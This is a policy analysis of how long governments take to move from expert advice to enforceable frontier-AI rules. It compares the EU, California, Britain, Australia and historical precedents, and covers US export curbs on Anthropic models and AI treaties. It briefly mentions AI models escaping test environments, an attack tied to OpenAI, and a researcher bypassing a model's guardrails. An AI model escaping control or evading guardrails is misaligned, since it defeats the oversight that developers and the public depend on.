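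South Korea took longer, and its rules have received more public scrutiny. Journalists know how many companies have contacted the help desk, campaigners have criticized the decree in detail, and opposition legislators have proposed stricter rules. This scrutiny has made the Act's weakness obvious but hasn't yet fixed it. Japan avoided most of that conflict by leaving out penalties. It can update its guidelines without returning to parliament, which suits a technology that changes quickly, but careless developers can exploit that flexibility.

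## How long does it take to get from expert advice to an enforceable rule?

California took fifteen months to go from convening its experts to having binding duties on frontier developers in force. The EU took about eight years to go from its first expert group on AI to having the power to fine them. Britain has had experts working since 2023 and still has no bill.

Four older cases help show whether AI is unusual. In the 1980s Britain had to decide what scientists could do with human embryos. In the 1970s American biologists feared that moving genes between species (recombinant DNA) might create a dangerous microbe. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, led to the US drug law of 1962. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts.

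| Case | Expert body created | Advice published | Bill or draft proposed | Law or rule adopted | Duty applies | Penalties possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | June 2018 | April 2019 | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | September 2024 | June 2025 (draft in March) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
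| Illinois, SB 315 | Drew on California's law | – | 2025–26 session | By September 2026 | Audits from 2028 | For audits, 2028 at the earliest |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | No single body | – | November 2024 (merged bill) | December 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest, except for serious harm |
| China, generative AI measures | The agency's own staff | – | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | August 2023 |
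| Britain, frontier AI | 2023 | May 2024 and November 2026 | No government bill | – | – | – |
| Britain, embryo research | July 1982 | July 1984 | November 1989 | November 1990 | August 1991 | August 1991 |
| US, recombinant DNA | October 1974 | February 1975 | December 1975 | June 1976 | June 1976 | June 1976 (loss of funding) |
| US, drug testing | December 1959 (Senate hearings) | 1961 | April 1961 | October 1962 | October 1962 | October 1962 |
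| US, company accounts | 1998 (audit panel) | August 2000 | February 2002 | July 2002 | August 2002 | August 2002 |

### Where the months go

Legislating was the slowest stage in the EU. The Commission's proposal took 37 months to become law because the Parliament and 27 governments had to agree on a text that covers far more than frontier models. Frontier developers then had another 27 months before the Commission could fine them.

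California's legislature took less than nine months, and the experts worked alongside it instead of finishing first. The fifteen-month total slightly understates the time needed, because legislators had spent much of 2024 on the bill that Newsom vetoed. They already had a draft and knew what he would refuse to sign. Counted from that first bill, the total is 23 months.

In South Korea the delay came after the vote. Its single-chamber legislature passed the merged bill within a month, but the duties didn't apply to companies for another 13 months, with ordinary fines at least a year after that. In Illinois the wait also comes at the end, since large developers don't need an audit until 2028. China had no legislature to persuade, and its slowest stage was the three months between the draft and the final text.

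Britain's slowest stage on frontier AI has been deciding whether to have a bill. The same was true of embryo research.

### Five years without a bill

The British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in July 1982, four years after the first IVF baby was born. Its terms of reference, which *Warnock and its contested legacy in relation to donor conceived families* quotes, covered "recent and potential developments", so the members had to think about techniques that nobody had invented yet. Although they considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and another 695 letters and submissions from the public, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, they reported within two years.

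Ministers then took five years and four months to introduce a bill. People disagreed deeply about whether anyone should experiment on embryos at all. In 1985 a backbench bill to ban such research won a large majority in its first major vote, but opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. No scandal forced the government to choose. Once ministers introduced their bill, Parliament passed it in just under a year.

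In 1985 two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, and the statutory regulator that took over in 1991 could build on its experience. The AI Security Institute could provide similar experience for a British AI regulator. But the voluntary authority may also have made it easier for ministers to delay legislation.

Unlike AI experts, the Warnock committee had the advantage of a limit that an inspector could check. It recommended that no researcher keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet* explains that an embryo's nervous system starts to develop at about 17 days, and that the committee subtracted a few days to be safe. The closest equivalent for AI, a threshold for training compute, is a much cruder guide.

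### Scandals and ready drafts

The two American laws that followed scandals moved very quickly at the end. In both cases, legislators already had something to work with.

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959 and introduced a bill in April 1961, mainly out of concern about high prices. By the summer of 1962 his colleagues had badly weakened it. On 15 July the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market. President Kennedy signed a much stronger version into law 87 days later. Companies now had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe, though the new test did not apply to drugs already on sale for another two years. The slowest stage was the bill's 18 months in Congress, and Kefauver was losing for the first 15 of them.

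An expert panel examined the quality of company audits and reported in August 2000, so Congress could draw on its work after Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Michael Oxley, who chaired a House committee, introduced a bill the following February. Stricter proposals moved slowly in the Senate until the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a multibillion-dollar accounting fraud on 25 June 2002. President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act five weeks later.

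From 29 August 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally, which took only a signature. The most demanding duty, an outside audit of internal controls, did not apply to large companies until financial years ending in mid-November 2004 or later, 27 months after the Act. It required a standard, trained auditors and a new body to supervise the auditors. A law on frontier AI would probably also introduce incident reporting early and meaningful audits much later.

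The summer of 2026 resembled the early stages of these cases more than the late ones. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack, and two days later members of Congress introduced two frontier AI bills. The bills were already drafted but lacked the votes to pass. Enron alone did not get Sarbanes-Oxley passed either; that took a second, larger scandal.

### An agency with a lever

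The recombinant DNA rules did not require legislation. Biologists at a 1973 conference decided to make their worries public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. On 26 July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford and his colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance genes their species did not already have, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.

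Scientists then met at Asilomar in California on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, published its guidelines on 23 June 1976. Turning the scientists' principles into detailed rules took 16 months and was the longest stage.

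The NIH could act because it paid for the research. A laboratory that broke the guidelines risked losing its grant. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, the guidelines were binding only for NIH-funded work, though other federal agencies adopted them and they influenced private companies. Members of Congress proposed bills to cover everybody, but none became law. The NIH also loosened the rules easily as scientists came to understand the risks better.

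This precedent is less encouraging for AI than it looks. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so no science agency can set terms for how they train models. The scientists at Asilomar had already paused some of their own experiments, while AI companies have been weakening their promises to pause.

### The laws that never came

Most rows in the table are cases where advice became law, so the table makes this look easier than it is. Suppose ten governments appoint experts and three pass a law within two years. Those three might take 18 months on average, but we can't tell from that average how long the other seven will take, or whether they will ever pass a law.

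In Britain, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes introduced a bill in 2023 that would have created an AI Authority to coordinate regulators. The House of Lords passed it in May 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the general election. Holmes was still arguing for a law in February 2026, in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026).

That same May, the Commons science committee told the next government to be ready to legislate if the hands-off approach proved insufficient. Its inquiry had begun in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Computer Weekly reported. A draft government bill was due by the end of 2024, and a public consultation was expected after the autumn of 2025. Neither had appeared by the spring of 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The King's Speech in May 2026 contained no AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026*.

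In Washington, the frontier AI bill that Jay Obernolte introduced began as part of a 269-page draft that as many as eight House committees would have had to consider. He and his co-author split the draft into separate bills. Eleven of them cleared the science committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process," according to Saxena.

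Gaps in a law can last for years after it passes. In a Commons debate in December 2025, an MP complained that Parliament had left deepfake pornography out of the Online Safety Act of 2023 and was only then dealing with it. The MP called rules that arrive so late "damage control", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025).

### When could Britain have an enforceable law?

Adding up plausible lengths for each stage gives a rough estimate of the time needed for the kind of law the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended on 18 November 2026, with a regulator that can penalise frontier developers. This assumes that penalties start on the same day as the duties.

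| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government introduces a bill | June 2027 | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Parliament passes it | March 2028 (9 months) | January 2029 (12 months) | January 2032 (19 months) |
| Duties and penalties start | September 2028 (6 months) | January 2030 (12 months) | June 2033 (17 months) |
| Total since the committee's report | 22 months | 38 months | 79 months |

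To meet the fast date, ministers would have to accept the committee's main recommendations in their January reply, skip the usual white paper and introduce a short bill in the first weeks of the next parliamentary session, which should begin around the middle of 2027. Nine months in Parliament is realistic for a bill with government support. The Data (Use and Access) Bill took eight, and Mondaq called even that "protracted". Six months is very little time to set up a regulator, so the new body would probably have to borrow staff from the AI Security Institute. New international technical standards could save some drafting time. According to 10 Downing Street, the institute was due to publish details of them before the G20 meeting in Miami.

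The middle estimate gives ministers the rest of 2027 to consult and settle their differences. It then gives Parliament a year to pass the law, as it needed for embryo research, and companies a year to prepare, as the EU did for general-purpose models. Breese reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Parliament's committees haven't narrowed the options much. The business committee suggests that Britain may need five overlapping approaches, from targeted rules to a digital rights framework and an international convention. The human rights committee wants due diligence across the whole AI supply chain, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

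In the slow case, the government introduces no bill before the next general election, which must take place by August 2029, and the new government needs most of a year to write one. The last two stages then take as long as they did for the Online Safety Act. The government published the white paper for that Act in April 2019. Parliament received the bill in March 2022 and passed it in October 2023, and the first major duties became enforceable in March 2025, almost six years after the white paper.

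The first row matters most, because leaving the decision to the next government would add three years, while a slow Parliament would add ten months. Burnham's evidence to MPs on 30 November is mixed on whether the government will decide now. He said that people in the leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A bill with industry support would move faster. But he offered his four principles as "the start of a new conversation", mainly for the G20.

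Burnham also told MPs that the decisive choices about AI would be made around the time of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. If he is right, even a rule made on the fast timetable would arrive about nine months too late. A narrower reporting duty could come sooner if ministers add one to the cyber bill already before Parliament.

### When could Australia?

The time for Australia is measured from 10 November 2026, when the government announced that it would legislate. It therefore excludes the period before a government commits to legislation, which is the stage where Britain is stuck.

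| Stage | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government introduces a bill | March 2027 | August 2027 | February 2029 |
| Parliament passes it | June 2027 (3 months) | December 2027 (4 months) | December 2029 (10 months) |
| Duties and penalties start | December 2027 (6 months) | December 2028 (12 months) | June 2031 (18 months) |
| Total since the announcement | 13 months | 25 months | 55 months |

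A bill in early 2027 is possible because some of the work began before the announcement. Officials had taken comments until 9 October on draft AI standards, which included incident reporting by companies that train models in Australia (International Business Times, *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards*). On the day of the announcement, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said his government was already writing AI legislation that would include the new regulator (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

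Parliament's AI committee also worked fast. Parliament set it up in August, and it had published its final report by 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report fills in some details the government had left open, such as how independent evaluators would work inside a company.

Opposition may be fairly weak. The committee has members from both main parties, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told it that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the one in June, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It is less clear whether companies would support the rest of the package.

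The best Australian precedent is the ban on social media accounts for children under 16. Parliament passed it in November 2024, eight days after the government introduced the bill, and it took effect about a year later. The eSafety Commissioner, which enforces the ban, has existed since 2015, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. The AI regulator doesn't exist yet, so a year between the law passing and its first duties taking effect seems a reasonable middle assumption, and six months an optimistic one.

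Australia's main risk is putting too much in the bill, because each addition brings in another industry with objections. The draft standards also cover the electricity and water that data centres use. The committee made 46 recommendations, including a licensing system for AI infrastructure that Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) calls "a hefty legal initiative". The committee also wants changes to copyright, and the review of the June incident suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to prevent a model from doing harm.

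A federal election is due in 2028. A large bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and the next government would have to start again. The slow estimate is based on this happening. Ministers could reduce this risk by putting the safety duties in a separate bill.

In either country, a grace period like South Korea's would delay the first ordinary fine by at least another year.

### How far AI moves in the meantime

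METR, one of the two organisations that analysed the Hugging Face attack, tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It measures how long each task takes a skilled human, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. If the trend continues,

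growth = 2^(months ÷ 4)

so California's fifteen months correspond to 3.75 doublings, or about a thirteenfold increase. A model that could handle a one-hour task when Newsom convened his experts would have a successor that could handle a 13-hour task when the duties took effect. The same formula gives a 45-fold increase over Britain's fast estimate of 22 months and about 76-fold over Australia's middle estimate of 25.

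Measurements are available for part of California's interval. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the time horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. This fivefold increase in nine months is close to what a four-month doubling time would produce. METR later corrected a modelling problem that had inflated recent results by up to about a fifth.

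The thirteenfold figure depends heavily on the doubling time. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, which would make the figure about 35-fold. The average since 2019 was about seven months, which would make it between four- and fivefold. METR also considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks of that length. The best models had reached that length by the spring of 2026.

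Extrapolating over several years is even less reliable. Over 79 months, the slow estimate for Britain, the formula gives an increase of nearly 900,000 times. A model that can do 16-hour tasks today would then be able to do tasks that take a person about 7,000 working years. Nobody has evidence that the trend could continue for that long, and it is unclear what such a task would be.

Even an accurate figure would not measure risk. The tasks are mostly software and related work with answers a computer can check, and the threshold is only a 50% success rate. The harm a model can do also depends on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how good the defences are. Risk may also rise unevenly with task length. An increase from one minute to 13 minutes might make almost no difference to an attacker, while an increase from one day to two weeks could allow a model to complete a whole attack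 by itself.

A fixed compute threshold or a list of required tests can be out of date before it applies. A duty to report escapes from a test environment is less affected by delay, because it makes as much sense for a model that works alone for two weeks as for one that works for an hour. The business committee concluded that regulation will need to become "more flexible to keep pace with technological change". In practice, that means putting the lasting duties in the statute and letting a regulator change the numbers, though California's legislature kept that power for itself.

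## Could governments act faster, and what would speed cost?

Governments can act within hours if they already have a suitable power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. But legislatures wrote most of these powers for other problems. Those powers cover only part of what a frontier developer does, and judges may decide that some don't cover AI models.

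### The export restriction on Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary. In it, he ordered the company to get a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied "until further notice" and carried civil and criminal penalties. A foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered some of Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

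Fable was a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The government acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around those guardrails and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's guardrails before its launch.

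The legal ground differed from this apparent trigger. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this.

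On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos again because talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days. CMOtech reported that Anthropic had by then trained a new filter, which the company said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary coding. Government researchers tested the old and new protections.

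Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for future models. The department reserved the right to require a licence again if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In under three weeks, officials had obtained promises of reporting and cooperation that no federal AI law requires, but from only one company.

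### Is using a model an export?

No judge ruled on the restriction. Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

Legion had a serious argument, because a person who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests some legislators thought it lacked that power.

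The government could reply that a rival can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would be enough, because the export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

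A challenge would also be difficult because Congress exempted export controls from the general law on agency decisions. A company can't win simply by showing that the department gave poor reasons. It has to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The lawsuit would probably have had a fair chance on the first ground, but the restriction ended before a court could consider it.

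### What the letter cost

The government wanted to keep the models from foreign adversaries, but for two weeks it also cut off American companies that were using Mythos to defend their networks. Reddie calls export controls a "blunt tool" partly for this reason. Export law mostly deals with things that cross a border, whereas companies keep their models in the United States and sell access worldwide.

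Critics also objected to how the government made the decision. Ten days before the letter, Trump had created a voluntary process for reviewing models before release. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter in effect imposed compulsory approval with even less process. The Cato Institute asked why the government had singled out Anthropic when other companies offered models with advanced hacking skills. Both organisations generally favour light regulation, but Anthropic, which supports letting the government block unsafe releases, made a similar complaint and wants a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

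A letter to one company can also influence others. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the White House's request, but said such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Hoefer warns that decisions like these can add up to something like a rule before any public debate.

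### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have an emergency power, designed for their industry, to ground aircraft. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day and the EU a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first said it had no basis for doing so. It grounded the model on 13 March, without needing a new law, after new satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved similarly. The 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing changed the software involved and the FAA revised pilot training.

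The FAA must approve an aircraft model before it can carry passengers, so the agency could suspend a permission it had already given. The FAA also had detailed records about the aircraft and published standards that Boeing had to meet before flights could resume. A frontier AI model needs no federal approval, and Fable had no published standard to meet. This partly explains why the department and Anthropic had to negotiate the terms for lifting the restriction.

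The FAA could also have grounded the 737 MAX after the first crash. Instead, it warned pilots how to respond to the fault and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA had also relied on Boeing employees for much of the original safety certification. An AI regulator with the power to halt a release could make the same mistake if most of its evidence came from the developer.

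### Other ways to act without a long statute

| Power | Who holds it | How soon it could work | What it can require | How a court could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence-production and emergency powers | The US president; British ministers in an emergency | Days to months | In the US, information and priority for government orders; in Britain, a wide range of temporary rules | By finding that the law doesn't cover the order, or that there is no emergency |
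| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Hours | A licence before foreigners get the technology | By finding that using a model is not an export |
| Purchasing conditions | Government buyers | Weeks to months | Tests, audits and reports from suppliers | By finding that the government is punishing a company unlawfully |
| Consumer protection | FTC and state attorneys general | Months for information, often years for a judgment | Truthful claims and, after a settlement or judgment, changes in conduct | By finding no deception or harm, or that an order is too vague |
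| Secondary legislation | Ministers and agencies | Usually months | Whatever the earlier law allows | By finding that the rules go beyond that law |
| A short act | The legislature | Days to months | Access to models, incident reports and a power to halt releases | In the US, by finding it unconstitutional; in Britain, only by overturning decisions made under it |

President Biden used the Defense Production Act to impose his reporting duty, but an administration can also use it to remove safeguards. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without limits on mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Courts can react quickly when a president exceeds his powers. In 1952 Harry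 Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no power to do so.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The regulations lapse within seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days unless ministers renew them. An AI agent disabling hospitals might justify such regulations, but an alarming test result probably wouldn't. Ministers did not use this power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

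Secondary legislation is slower, but it is fairer because it normally applies to a whole industry. Mondaq suggests that the Commerce Department could publish technical criteria for the models that concern it, so that every developer would know whether its models were affected. American agencies usually have to consult the public before making a rule, though they can skip this step for good cause. Since 2024, US judges have stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so stretching an old statute to cover AI is riskier than it was.

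### The government as a customer

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Seven weeks after the order, on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A purchasing condition can take effect quickly, but this one was meant to remove restrictions that the developer considered essential to safety.

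Hegseth also banned every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. A federal judge in California blocked the measures within about a month and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given the company no chance to respond first. The government conceded that no statute allowed the ban on contractors. The law on supply chain risks covers sabotage and similar subversion by an adversary, whereas Anthropic had openly disagreed about contract terms.

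On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law. The judges held, two to one, that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary, and that Anthropic's motives didn't matter, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

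The California judge also accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers. Requiring suppliers to report escapes or let outsiders test their models would therefore be fairly safe in court, since those conditions concern the product the government is buying. Telling suppliers to boycott an unsafe developer altogether would be much riskier.

### The Federal Trade Commission inquiry

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can demand documents and answers under its existing powers, and it can study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. This makes an inquiry a quick way to get information about incidents that companies have not reported.

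Turning the information into a safeguard takes longer. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions about AI partnerships, and its staff reported a year later. If the current inquiry takes as long, its findings will not appear until the second half of 2027. The commission would then need to show that a company had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind.

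An order also has to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to have a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to keep AI test environments reasonably secure could fail for the same reason. To make its orders specific, an American agency could use practices from the technical standards that Britain's AI Security Institute is drafting.

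### A short act now, details later

Britain's Parliament can legislate in days when ministers want it to. On 19 February 2008, ministers introduced a bill to nationalise the failing bank Northern Rock, and it became law two days later. The resulting Banking (Special Provisions) Act gave the Treasury broad powers over failing banks, but the powers to take them over lasted only a year. Parliament used that year to pass a fuller law, the Banking Act 2009.

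A similar act on frontier AI could give the AI Security Institute a right to see models, require developers to report escapes, and let a minister suspend a release for 90 days. Parliament could make the act expire after two years. Passing it would take much less time than the 22 months in the fast estimate for Britain, which assumes a normal bill and a new regulator.

An emergency AI bill would give members of Parliament little time to find mistakes, and it would give ministers broad powers with few published limits. The Treasury had five months between the run on Northern Rock and the bill to nationalise the bank, so officials knew what they wanted, whereas British ministers still disagree about how far AI rules should go. They could prepare a short bill now for use after a serious incident, much as earlier drafts helped Congress after thalidomide and Enron.

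### The dispute over early rules

People who want rules soon usually start from the fact that some harms are irreversible. Nobody can recall an engineered virus once it spreads, but a legislature can amend a bad law. Suppose a rule costs companies $100 million a year and would prevent one in ten of the disasters it targets, each of which would do $1 trillion of damage. The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of a disaster, *p*, satisfies

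*p* × 0.1 × $1 trillion > $100 million

so it is worth having if that chance is above 0.1%. Of course, nobody can measure *p* or the rule's effect with much confidence. But a government that waits for firm evidence may get it from the disaster itself.

Opponents reply that laws are hard to correct, because companies invest in compliance and politicians move on to other issues. The evidence is mixed. President Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day in office, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI within eight months. But three American states have copied a definition that let the Hugging Face attack go unreported, and none is known to have corrected it.

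The compute threshold is the standard example of a bad early measure. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that rate, if a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, an equally capable model could be trained two years from now with an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25. That is far below California's threshold and only just above the EU's. A developer can also make a model more capable by giving it more computing time when people use it, which doesn't count towards the training total.

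A legislature could let a regulator update the threshold, as the European Commission can. But companies will lobby the regulator for a threshold that suits them, and an American court could object if the legislature gave no guidance on how to set it.

Early rules may also favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more revenue. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, and that the vendors' market became 17% more concentrated. The revenue threshold in California and New York reduces this problem by exempting start-ups. It also gives an advantage to companies just below it, but that may be an acceptable trade-off.

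The fear that developers will move abroad is more convincing for limits on training than for rules on sales. A company that leaves Europe still has to follow the AI Act to sell its model there, but it could avoid a European limit on training by training the model in another country and using it only internally.

Sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, partly answer all these objections because they make legislators review rules that would otherwise stay in force by default. But they can also remove a good rule by accident. In autumn 2025, a US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks because Congress had not renewed it in time. An AI law could reduce this danger by giving the emergency powers an expiry date but making the duty to report incidents permanent.

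### Slowing development instead

Governments would have less need to hurry if AI advanced more slowly. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, argued for slowing development to give them time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took up the idea in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators inside a company could tell outsiders how fast it was moving, though they would not slow its work by themselves.

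A slowdown in AI progress could greatly reduce how far AI advances before a new law takes effect. Over the 22 months of Britain's fast estimate, task length would grow 45-fold if it doubled every four months, but less than sevenfold if it doubled every eight. To get the same benefit without a slowdown, Britain would need its law in force within 11 months.

The Trump administration rejects the idea. In September the president said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and his officials argue that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei's proposal for global cooperation partly addresses this concern, but a slowdown among American companies alone would not. How much time those companies could safely give up depends on their lead, which outsiders can only estimate. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has also implied that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary,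 pointing to his company's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

There are other reasons for doubt. The companies calling for a slower pace already lead the market, so a slowdown could protect them from challengers. An agreement among them would raise the same antitrust concerns as the White House Accord. Progress might also speed up after a pause if companies kept buying chips and improving their methods during it, then put all of it to use at once. A limit on compute alone would be especially vulnerable to this.

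Governments might also waste the time a pause gave them, as Britain arguably did after the Warnock report on embryo research. A pause tied to particular tasks, such as setting up a regulator and testing its methods, would be harder to waste than one with only an end date. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, is about 6% of the time Britain would need to make a law, even on the fast estimate.

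## Could an international agreement bind governments and companies, and by when?

A treaty can bind governments, which can then bind companies through domestic law. The only AI treaty open for signature took two years to negotiate and was still not in force in late October 2026. No government appears to have proposed a binding text on frontier AI for any of the big meetings planned for 2027. A narrow agreement on reporting incidents could take as little as six months once governments wanted one, but limits on development would probably take until the early 2030s.

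### How a treaty comes to bind

Suppose 20 governments want a treaty that requires them to warn one another whenever an AI model escapes its developer's control. Their diplomats negotiate and adopt a text, and ministers then sign it. Signing usually shows only that a government intends to join, although a signatory shouldn't do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government takes on the duties when it ratifies the treaty, normally after approval at home. The treaty enters into force when enough governments have ratified it, and it binds only those that have.

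In the United States, the president must send a treaty to the Senate, and two-thirds of the senators present must approve it before it can be ratified. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement instead. For example, in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and the agreement took effect the day they signed it.

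A treaty affects companies only at the last stage, national law. If a treaty required governments to collect incident reports, OpenAI would have no new duty until a legislature or regulator created one. A treaty therefore doesn't avoid the delays of national legislation, though it can give legislators a common text and a deadline. It is also harder to enforce than a national law, because usually no court can fine a government for breaking it. Other governments can complain, retaliate or stop complying themselves.

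### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. They adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September.

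Governments that join the Convention must make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people should be able to tell when content comes from an AI system, and should have a remedy if a system violates their rights. Governments must also have a way to assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and consider whether to ban or suspend some uses. The Convention does not set a deadline for reporting incidents, require tests of frontier models or provide for fines.

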